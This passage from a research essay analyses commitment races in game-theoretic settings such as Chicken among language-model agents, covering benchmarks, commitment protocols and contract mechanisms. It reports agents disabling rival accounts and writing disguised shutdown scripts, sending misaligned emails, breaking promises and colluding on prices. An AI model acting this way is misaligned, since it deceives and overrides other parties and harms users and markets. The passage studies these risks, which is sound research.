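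These correlations come from too few models to rule out a substantial relation. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.16 across eight models is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. For the 12 vending models, the range is roughly −0.6 to 0.5. *GT-HarmBench* also found no clear relationship between capability and social welfare, though with only 15 models.

### Companies, generations and depth of reasoning

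With more models, it is possible to follow changes within each company. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models and 38 games. In a group of ten games that includes Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across generations of Google's:

| OpenAI model | Cooperation | Google model | Cooperation |
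|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Google's models became more cooperative as they became more capable, which suggests that greater capability does not by itself make models less cooperative. The company that made a model predicted cooperation better than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. In the vending simulation, however, rates of misaligned email varied much more between models from the same company than between company averages. A company's training may therefore affect one kind of behaviour consistently but not another, although the vending averages cover only three to five models per company.

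The study puts Chicken and high-stakes Chicken in a category called "risk", along with a signalling game and a cheap-talk game. Models differed much less in this category, where 20 of the 25 had a risk-taking index below 0.09. This fits the finding in *GT-HarmBench* that most models swerve in Chicken, including some that rarely cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the index is an average over four games, so it can't show which models crashed or whether the higher stakes made them more careful.

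In Chicken, the models also played against four fixed strategies. If one of these always goes straight, the study's public data may already show how models respond to a rival that never yields.

The study also measured how many steps ahead models reason. In one game, players win by guessing closest to two thirds of the average guess, so they need to think about what others will guess and what others expect them to guess. Scores for this kind of reasoning ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Differences in strategic skill are therefore unlikely to explain most of the differences in cooperation.

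Reasoning further ahead has no consistent effect in Chicken anyway. In what economists call level-*k* reasoning, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below. With the standard payoffs:

- A level-1 driver swerves, because someone who goes straight half the time is too dangerous to challenge.
- A level-2 driver expects the other to swerve, so it goes straight.
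- A level-3 driver expects the other to go straight, so it swerves.

The pattern then repeats. Two level-2 drivers crash, while two level-1 or two level-3 drivers both swerve. A driver that moves from level 2 to level 3 no longer crashes into its own copy, but it also no longer beats a level-1 rival.

### What differs besides capability

The studies compare different things, and only one includes Chicken itself:

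| Study | What counts as more capable | Likeness to Chicken | Could agents commit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | A population with varied models, learning and tribes | Partial, with no disastrous crash | No | More overload when the resource is scarce, less when it is plentiful |
| Willis and colleagues | Newer models | Close in one of three games | Yes, through fixed programs that others could not read | Lower group payoffs when told to exploit |
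| Yadav and colleagues | A higher Chatbot Arena score | None, since helping is free | No | No clear relation with group output |
| Li and colleagues | More profit when running a business alone | Slight | No, but they could make promises | No clear relation with misaligned emails, but flagship models' own profits fell most |
| *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* | Newer or larger models | Includes two versions of Chicken | No | Cooperation fell at OpenAI and rose at Google, while most models avoided risk |

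A new release usually changes both how capable a model is and how it has been trained to be helpful, honest or considerate. The last round of a ten-round game shows how much such training might matter. A purely selfish player has no reason to cooperate in that round, because nobody can punish it later. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time until then, never did. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may just not have applied this reasoning. In either case, calling one model more capable would not explain the difference.

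Instructions and incentives also affect outcomes. When Yadav and colleagues gave agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled. Explicitly telling agents to ask for what they needed, share what others requested and submit finished tasks raised it by 83%. A ranking of models based on one prompt could therefore change if a sentence or two were added to the prompt.

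A fairer test would compare similarly trained models from one company that differ mainly in size, using several wordings of each prompt. It would measure separately whether a model can find the best move and whether it chooses that move, as Yadav and colleagues separated the ability to complete tasks from the willingness to share. Otherwise, the test could not distinguish a model that swerves for the other driver's benefit from one that swerves because it failed to find a way to win.

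### Playing copies and playing others

A model's results also depend on its opponent. In the study of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. At these rates, a model would cooperate about 71% of the time with opponents who cooperated in three quarters of rounds, and about 40% of the time with opponents who cooperated in two fifths of rounds.

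That gap is as large as the one between Anthropic's cheaper models (39% to 40%) and its most capable ones (69% to 72%). The cheaper models played against both other models and fixed strategies, while the most capable ones played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and opponent. The opponents could therefore explain some or all of the difference. The trends in OpenAI's and Google's small models are more reliable because those models all faced the same opponents.

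Li and colleagues also found that the odds of an email to a competitor being misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the sender had recently received a misaligned one from that competitor. A model that seems aggressive in one group may partly be responding to the others in it.

In Chicken, a change of opponents can reverse a ranking. Suppose an older model goes straight 5% of the time and a newer one 30% of the time, each independently of its opponent. With the standard payoffs, they expect:

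| Pairing | Older model | Newer model | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the older model | −0.025 each | | 0.25% |
| One of each | −0.40 | 0.10 | 1.5% |
| Two copies of the newer model | | −0.90 each | 9% |

A developer would conclude that the newer model was better at Chicken than the older one if each was tested only against the older model, but much worse if each was tested only against a copy of itself. Both conclusions would be correct for what they measured, since the first test measures how well a model does for itself and the second measures how well both players do together.

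Willis and colleagues simulated what happens when users switch to whatever earns the most. Their 512 users started with an even mixture of models and instructions, and less successful users tended to copy more successful ones. In groups of 64, an exploitative strategy was the most common choice at the end of every simulation, usually one written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how much of the possible gain in total welfare the users achieved by the end:

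| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public Goods Game | 20% | 12% |
| Collective Risk Dilemma | 52% | 20% |
| Fishing game | 73% | 5% |

The strategies that spread helped the users who chose them but hurt the group. In the Public Goods Game, nothing stops such strategies from spreading, because a player gains by not contributing no matter how many others do the same.

Two-player Chicken limits the spread of aggression, because going straight does worse than swerving once enough others go straight. If users meet at random and copy whichever of the two models gets the higher payoff, the newer model spreads only until a fifth of them use it. At that point, drivers go straight 10% of the time on average, as in the mixed equilibrium, and every user's expected payoff is −0.1. This is worse than the −0.025 they got when everyone used the older model, but much better than the −0.9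 they would get if everyone switched.

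## Whether AI agents should be given stronger means of commitment

A device that can hold Alice to a promise can usually also hold her to a threat. Researchers who want AI agents to have better commitment devices often worry in the same papers about how the agents would use them. Much depends on the design, since in Chicken a device that lets one driver bind herself without the other's consent has very different effects from one that binds both drivers only if both accept.

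### What binding promises make possible

Dafoe and colleagues treat commitment as one of four abilities needed for cooperation, along with understanding other agents, communicating with them and building institutions. In one of their examples, a driver needs to cross several busy lanes, and another driver would make room, but only if the first commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane. In another, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind, and would let them pass if their drivers could commit to not taking the space. Governments have the same problem. They may agree to share medical supplies in a pandemic, then come under great pressure to break the agreement once one starts.

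Software might be able to make promises that people can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that commits to erasing any private information it receives, whereas a person can't forget at will. An agent could also carry out an agreement with many complicated conditions. Without commitment devices, Hammond and colleagues expect people and other agents to trust AI agents very little, because agents can deceive, hide what they are doing and be deleted by their owners. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes commitment devices in the shared systems it proposes for governing how agents interact.

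### How the same devices cause harm

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use". Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can prove that paying will restore the victim's files. AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more common by letting an attacker attach complicated demands to a threat that is carried out automatically.

Automatic commitments can also be triggered by mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system was a deterrent partly because there would be little chance to override it, but that also made it dangerous. Giving operators a chance to override a system may not help much. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to intervene but trusted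 the system.

Hammond and colleagues want people to keep control of high-stakes decisions, but they point out that a commitment may be credible only if nobody can intervene. The payoffs in Chicken suggest a further problem. Suppose each driver has a human operator who steps in 80% of the time when a crash is about to happen and makes the driver swerve. If Alice has committed, Bob expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 from going straight. That is still worse than the −1 he gets by swerving, so her commitment works. (It would stop working if her operator stepped in more than about 82% of the time.)

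If both drivers commit, the operators cut the chance of a crash from 100% to 4%, and each driver's expected payoff is −0.4. That is better than the −1 from yielding, so each driver now does best to commit whatever the other does. Both then commit and crash 4% of the time, compared with 1% in the symmetric equilibrium without operators. The operators prevent most crashes between drivers who would have committed anyway, but they cause more crashes between careful drivers by giving them a reason to commit.

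### A delay before commitments bind

Another way to soften a race is to give drivers a last chance to catch the steering wheel. *Boomerang*, a post written during an AI safety research programme, proposes a protocol that does this. It needs a shared system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or an international body, that records when each agent published its commitment. The basic protocol has three rules:

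1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed time, such as a minute, and nobody can shorten it.
2. Before the minute is up, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. It opens the decision only afterwards.
3. An agent's decision may depend on another agent's decision only if its own minute ends later.

The agent seals its decision by publishing a short code computed from the text of the decision and some random characters. Nobody can work out the decision from the code, but once the agent reveals both the text and the characters, anyone can check that they match the code.

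In the post's example, Alice and Bob both commit because the news of her commitment doesn't reach him in time:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to go straight |
| 0:02 | Bob publishes the same commitment |
| 0:53 | Bob seals "If Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine" |
| 0:55 | Alice seals "I keep my commitment" |
| 1:01 | Alice's minute ends |
| 1:02 | Bob's minute ends |
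| 1:04 | Bob opens his decision |
| 1:07 | Alice opens hers, which binds her and releases him, so he swerves |

With the standard payoffs, Bob's decision gets him −1 if Alice keeps her commitment and 1 if she withdraws it. Keeping his own commitment regardless would get him −10 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it is never better. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her commitment and wins.

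Much of the protocol exists to prevent new races. If agents could end their minute early, both would rush to do so. They would also rush to prove that they had decided to stand firm if they could, so the protocol lets anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment. Alice therefore can't show Bob her decision without letting him cancel it. Sealing a decision very quickly might still hint that the agent won't withdraw, so the post suggests an earliest time for sealing.

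The race to publish first remains, but it no longer causes crashes. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to be first, each expects a payoff of 0 if both publish and −1 if only the other does. Both therefore publish, and one of them yields. The clock also distinguishes two copies of a model, which otherwise have nothing to tell them apart. But an agent with a faster connection could win every time, so agents would have a reason to spend money on speed.

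A fourth rule lets the drivers bargain. The post uses a version of Chicken in which the payoffs are 10 for winning, −20 for swerving and −100 for a crash. Bob proposes that they both stop, after which he will declare Alice the winner and pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. She needs to be sure he will follow through, so the rule lets him allow her to make her decision conditional on his later one. She can also reject the offer and hold out for a better one. The post suggests a deadline for offers, because otherwise she might reject one too late for Bob to make another.

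### Committing somewhere else

A reader of the post objected that a commitment an agent can withdraw isn't a commitment, and that whoever moves first would prefer a real one. Another commenter replied that the first mover loses nothing under the protocol, because its decision becomes final before the other agent's does. The post's author conceded that agents might find it too easy to commit elsewhere, and that preventing this would take "a crazy amount of cooperation".

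The delay makes the problem worse. Suppose Bob publishes first under the protocol. Half a minute later, Alice irrevocably binds herself by some other means and shows him. Bob can still withdraw and she can't, so he yields even though he was first. With the standard payoffs, the choice of whether to use the protocol looks like this:

| | Bob uses the protocol | Bob commits elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
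| **Alice uses the protocol** | 0, 0 on average | −1, 1 |
| **Alice commits elsewhere** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is again a game of Chicken. A penalty of more than 1 for committing elsewhere would remove the temptation to do so, and *Boomerang* suggests that participants impose one. But punishing others lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each participant would rather leave it to someone else. *Boomerang* also recommends adopting the protocol early, before any agent has an advantage to protect.

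Agents might also find ways around the rules. An agent could announce its decision and pay a reliable third party to seal it, so that only the third party would know the random characters needed to prove what the decision was. Or it could build a reputation for never withdrawing, hoping that future rivals would yield even if they had committed first.

### Commitments with conditions

In a game as simple as Chicken, a conditional commitment such as "If I came second, I swerve" might be enough without a delay. But an agent can define "second" only if it knows in advance every commitment its rival could make. The delay is more useful in complicated situations, where agents may need time to discover that their commitments conflict.

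The condition matters a great deal. The table shows what happens with four commitments Alice could make, both when Bob makes the same one and when he has already bound himself to go straight.

| Alice's commitment | Bob makes the same one | Bob is already bound to go straight |
|---|---|---|
| "I go straight" | Crash | Crash |
| "I swerve if you commit to swerving, and otherwise go straight" | Both swerve | Crash |
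| "I go straight unless you committed first" | Whoever was first wins | Bob wins |
| "We both swerve", which binds only if both accept | Both swerve | Bob wins |

In the second row, each commitment refers to the other, so the system enforcing them needs a way to resolve the circular reference. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* avoids the problem with a design like the one in the last row. Each agent proposes its own action, sees the other's proposal and then accepts or rejects the pair. The actions become binding only if both agents accept. The paper proves that this design makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

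Suppose Alice and Bob both propose to swerve in a game of Chicken, and will play the mixed equilibrium if either rejects the plan. Each gets 0 by accepting and −0.1 by rejecting, so both accept. If Alice had proposed to go straight instead, Bob would have rejected the plan, because he would get −1 by accepting and −0.1 by rejecting. She therefore can't use the device to force him to yield. But she might refuse to sign if she expects him to swerve anyway, and the device doesn't stop her from binding herself some other way.

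None of the four commitments can both avoid a crash with a driver who is already bound and prevent that driver from winning. Yudkowsky's rule of refusing some of the time is a compromise between these two goals.

### Making a crash less costly

Some researchers have tried to reduce the damage from conflict without settling who should yield. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the *safe Pareto improvement* in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the players' agents would otherwise have played, so the players don't need to predict what the agents will do.

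Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI drive for them, and they agree to fit padded bumpers that reduce each driver's loss in a crash from 10 to 5. If the AIs take the padding into account, each goes straight one time in five in the new mixed equilibrium, instead of one in ten. They then crash 4% of the time, and each driver's expected loss doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

The owners can avoid this by also telling their AIs to drive as if a crash still had a payoff of −10. The AIs then make the same choices they would have made without padding, so each game has the same result and crashes stay at 1%. Each driver's expected payoff improves from −0.1 to −0.05.

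A safe Pareto improvement works only if each owner can trust the other's instructions. If Bob's AI secretly took the padding into account while Alice's did not, Bob's AI would always go straight. Bob's expected payoff would then be 0.4 and Alice's would be −1.4. The improvement may therefore need its own commitment device, but one that holds an agent to its usual behaviour rather than to a new threat.

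In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Each program can include a way to renegotiate if the two would otherwise reach a bad outcome. They proved that, under certain conditions on what players believe about each other, each player prefers to allow renegotiation. Each is also willing to renegotiate at least until it gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. With the standard payoffs, that is −1, far better than a crash.

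The conditions on beliefs matter because a player might turn down padded bumpers too if it feared, like DiGiovanni's Clippy, that its rival would respond by demanding more.

### Four ways to help models cooperate

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models cooperate more when the rules make it worth their while. They used four games in which selfish players end up worse off than cooperative ones. Two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a Public Goods Game in which three players' contributions grow by half. The other two were:

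- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gets $2 more and the dearer one $2 less, so each wants to undercut the other.
- **Trust Game:** one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every model, including itself. Each model made 8,586 decisions.

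They then added one of four mechanisms. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the best-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Players keep meeting the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
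| Reputation, simple | Partners change, and players see each partner's record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, detailed | Players also see the records of their partner's past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with published rules choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the models then voted on the proposals. A model could still decline the winning proposal. Contracts produced the highest average, but the models didn't benefit equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, which was possible because contracts allowed payments between players, while Claude averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous.

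Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. But in their own experiments without a mechanism, all the recent models almost always defected, including the two that were not reasoning models. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced, but they didn't test this.

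*CoopEval* tests models in four main games and the Stag Hunt, but not in Chicken. It leaves out commitments by one player alone because these can't solve the four main games, where defecting remains the better choice. It therefore tests whether models can use agreements, but not whether they would use commitments to bully each other.

One of its theoretical results does apply to Chicken. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support any outcome that is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium. The result assumes detailed records for reputation and, where play repeats, a high enough chance of further rounds. It covers the outcome in which both drivers swerve, since that is better for both than the mixed equilibrium. But other equilibria may remain, including ones in which a driver always yields.

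A contract could do even better in Chicken. Suppose the drivers agree that anyone who goes straight while the other swerves must pay the other 1.5. Going straight alone then gets a driver −0.5 and swerving alone gets 0.5, so swerving is the best choice whatever the other driver does. But a driver who has already thrown out the steering wheel has no reason to sign the contract.

### Contracts that models negotiate themselves

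Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let pairs of models bargain more freely. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but gets nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

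Players could promise to pay for each other's later steps but didn't have to keep these promises. On average, models broke 32% of them when the time came to pay. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 30B.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game started. They tried three kinds:

| Contract | What it does | Share of the best possible total score | Games in which both players finished |
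|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 77% | 60% |
| Tile contract | Software automatically transfers chips for listed squares | 89% | 79% |
| Written contract | Another model reads the negotiation and decides what it covers | 75% | 57% |
| Points contract | Software transfers points when a player finishes | 78% | 62% |

The tile contract helped most. Written contracts sometimes did harm because players relied on them too much. On boards where both players needed help, written and tile contracts covered about the same number of squares, and usually neither covered enough. But players with written contracts arranged fewer additional trades, often saying that the contract had made trading unnecessary.

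On boards where only the blue player needed help, the tile contract raised that player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the other player's. The contracts were fairly even, perhaps because the stronger player failed to identify how to use its advantage.

In points contracts, the red player got about 60% of the negotiated points, even on boards where neither player had the stronger position. Wyse and colleagues interpret this as a first-mover advantage, but red always made the opening proposal, so the result could also come from some other effect of playing red. Tile contracts were close to equal, so any advantage from going first seems to depend on what the players are bargaining over.

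Making the opening proposal in this contract game didn't give a player the advantage of committing first in Chicken, because a proposal bound nobody. Both players had to accept a contract before it took effect, so neither could bind itself alone. Some models still acted as though they were committed. When the stronger player presented an offer as final in a points contract, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average, although nothing stopped it from accepting less.

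### When agents have incompatible goals

Models that bargain well over a contract may behave differently when they find another agent in their way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could end up running, so their goals conflicted.

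The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. Such a script resembles a conditional commitment, because it retaliates without the agent having to decide again. But agents sometimes disguised their scripts as harmless software or as another agent's work, and the disguised scripts could win only by force, not by getting a rival to yield.

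Conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, when all but one gave up, or when the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted and agreed to a truce, often asking a person to decide. Mythos 5, one of the more capable models tested, reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended.

Anthropic is cautious about treating this result as good news about capability, because its most capable models often locked the others out first and made peace later. They could recover because the lockout was reversible. If the commitment had been irreversible, they might have decided to make peace when it was already too late.

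Copies of a model also tended to make the same choices. In one test, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave their branches of a software project the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment. Copies in a commitment race could likewise make the same choice and crash.

### Choices for research

Hammond and colleagues recommend work that helps cooperation more than coercion, though they accept that nobody can separate the two completely. They suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations. An agent could use its reputation to make threats more believable, but it would first have to carry some out, at a loss to itself, and avoid punishment for doing so. They also want agents to be able to renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. In Chicken, renegotiation would weaken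 threats, which helps if the aim is to prevent a race.

Reputation helped models much less than contracts did in *CoopEval*, which makes identifiers look less promising on their own. Contracts that need both sides' consent are probably safer to try first than devices that bind one agent alone, because Alice can't use such a contract to force Bob to swerve. These contracts can still harm outsiders. When Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Tewolde and colleagues warn of the same danger.

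Better judgment about whom to trust also has mixed effects. Anthropic found that newer models were better at identifying which of several informants was lying. An agent with this skill should be harder to fool with a fake commitment, but it may also be quicker to recognise a real one and yield. Dafoe and colleagues recommend studying such downsides alongside the benefits, because learning to cooperate can be hard to separate from learning to coerce or compete.

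Hammond and colleagues also call for studies that demonstrate the risks and benefits of commitment before agents with this power become common. The two missing tests described earlier would suit this purpose. They would check whether models yield to a rival that is already bound and whether models race to bind themselves.

Hammond and colleagues also recommend testing agents with varied partners, because an agent trained with too few kinds of negotiator may be dangerously overconfident. Tewolde and colleagues tested every pairing of their models, while Wyse and colleagues paired models only with copies of themselves and list mixed pairs as future work.

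The Boomerang protocol shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one model follows the protocol as intended, keeping its commitment if it was first and withdrawing if it was second. Another always keeps its commitment, perhaps because it misunderstands the rules, much as models seem to disagree about what announcements mean. If each is equally likely to publish first, the standard payoffs give:

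| Pairing | Model that follows the order | Model that never withdraws | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the first model | 0 each | | 0 |
| One of each | −5.5 | −4.5 | 50% |
| Two copies of the second model | | −10 each | 100% |

A developer who tested the first model only against itself would never see a crash, even though half of its encounters with the second model would end in one.
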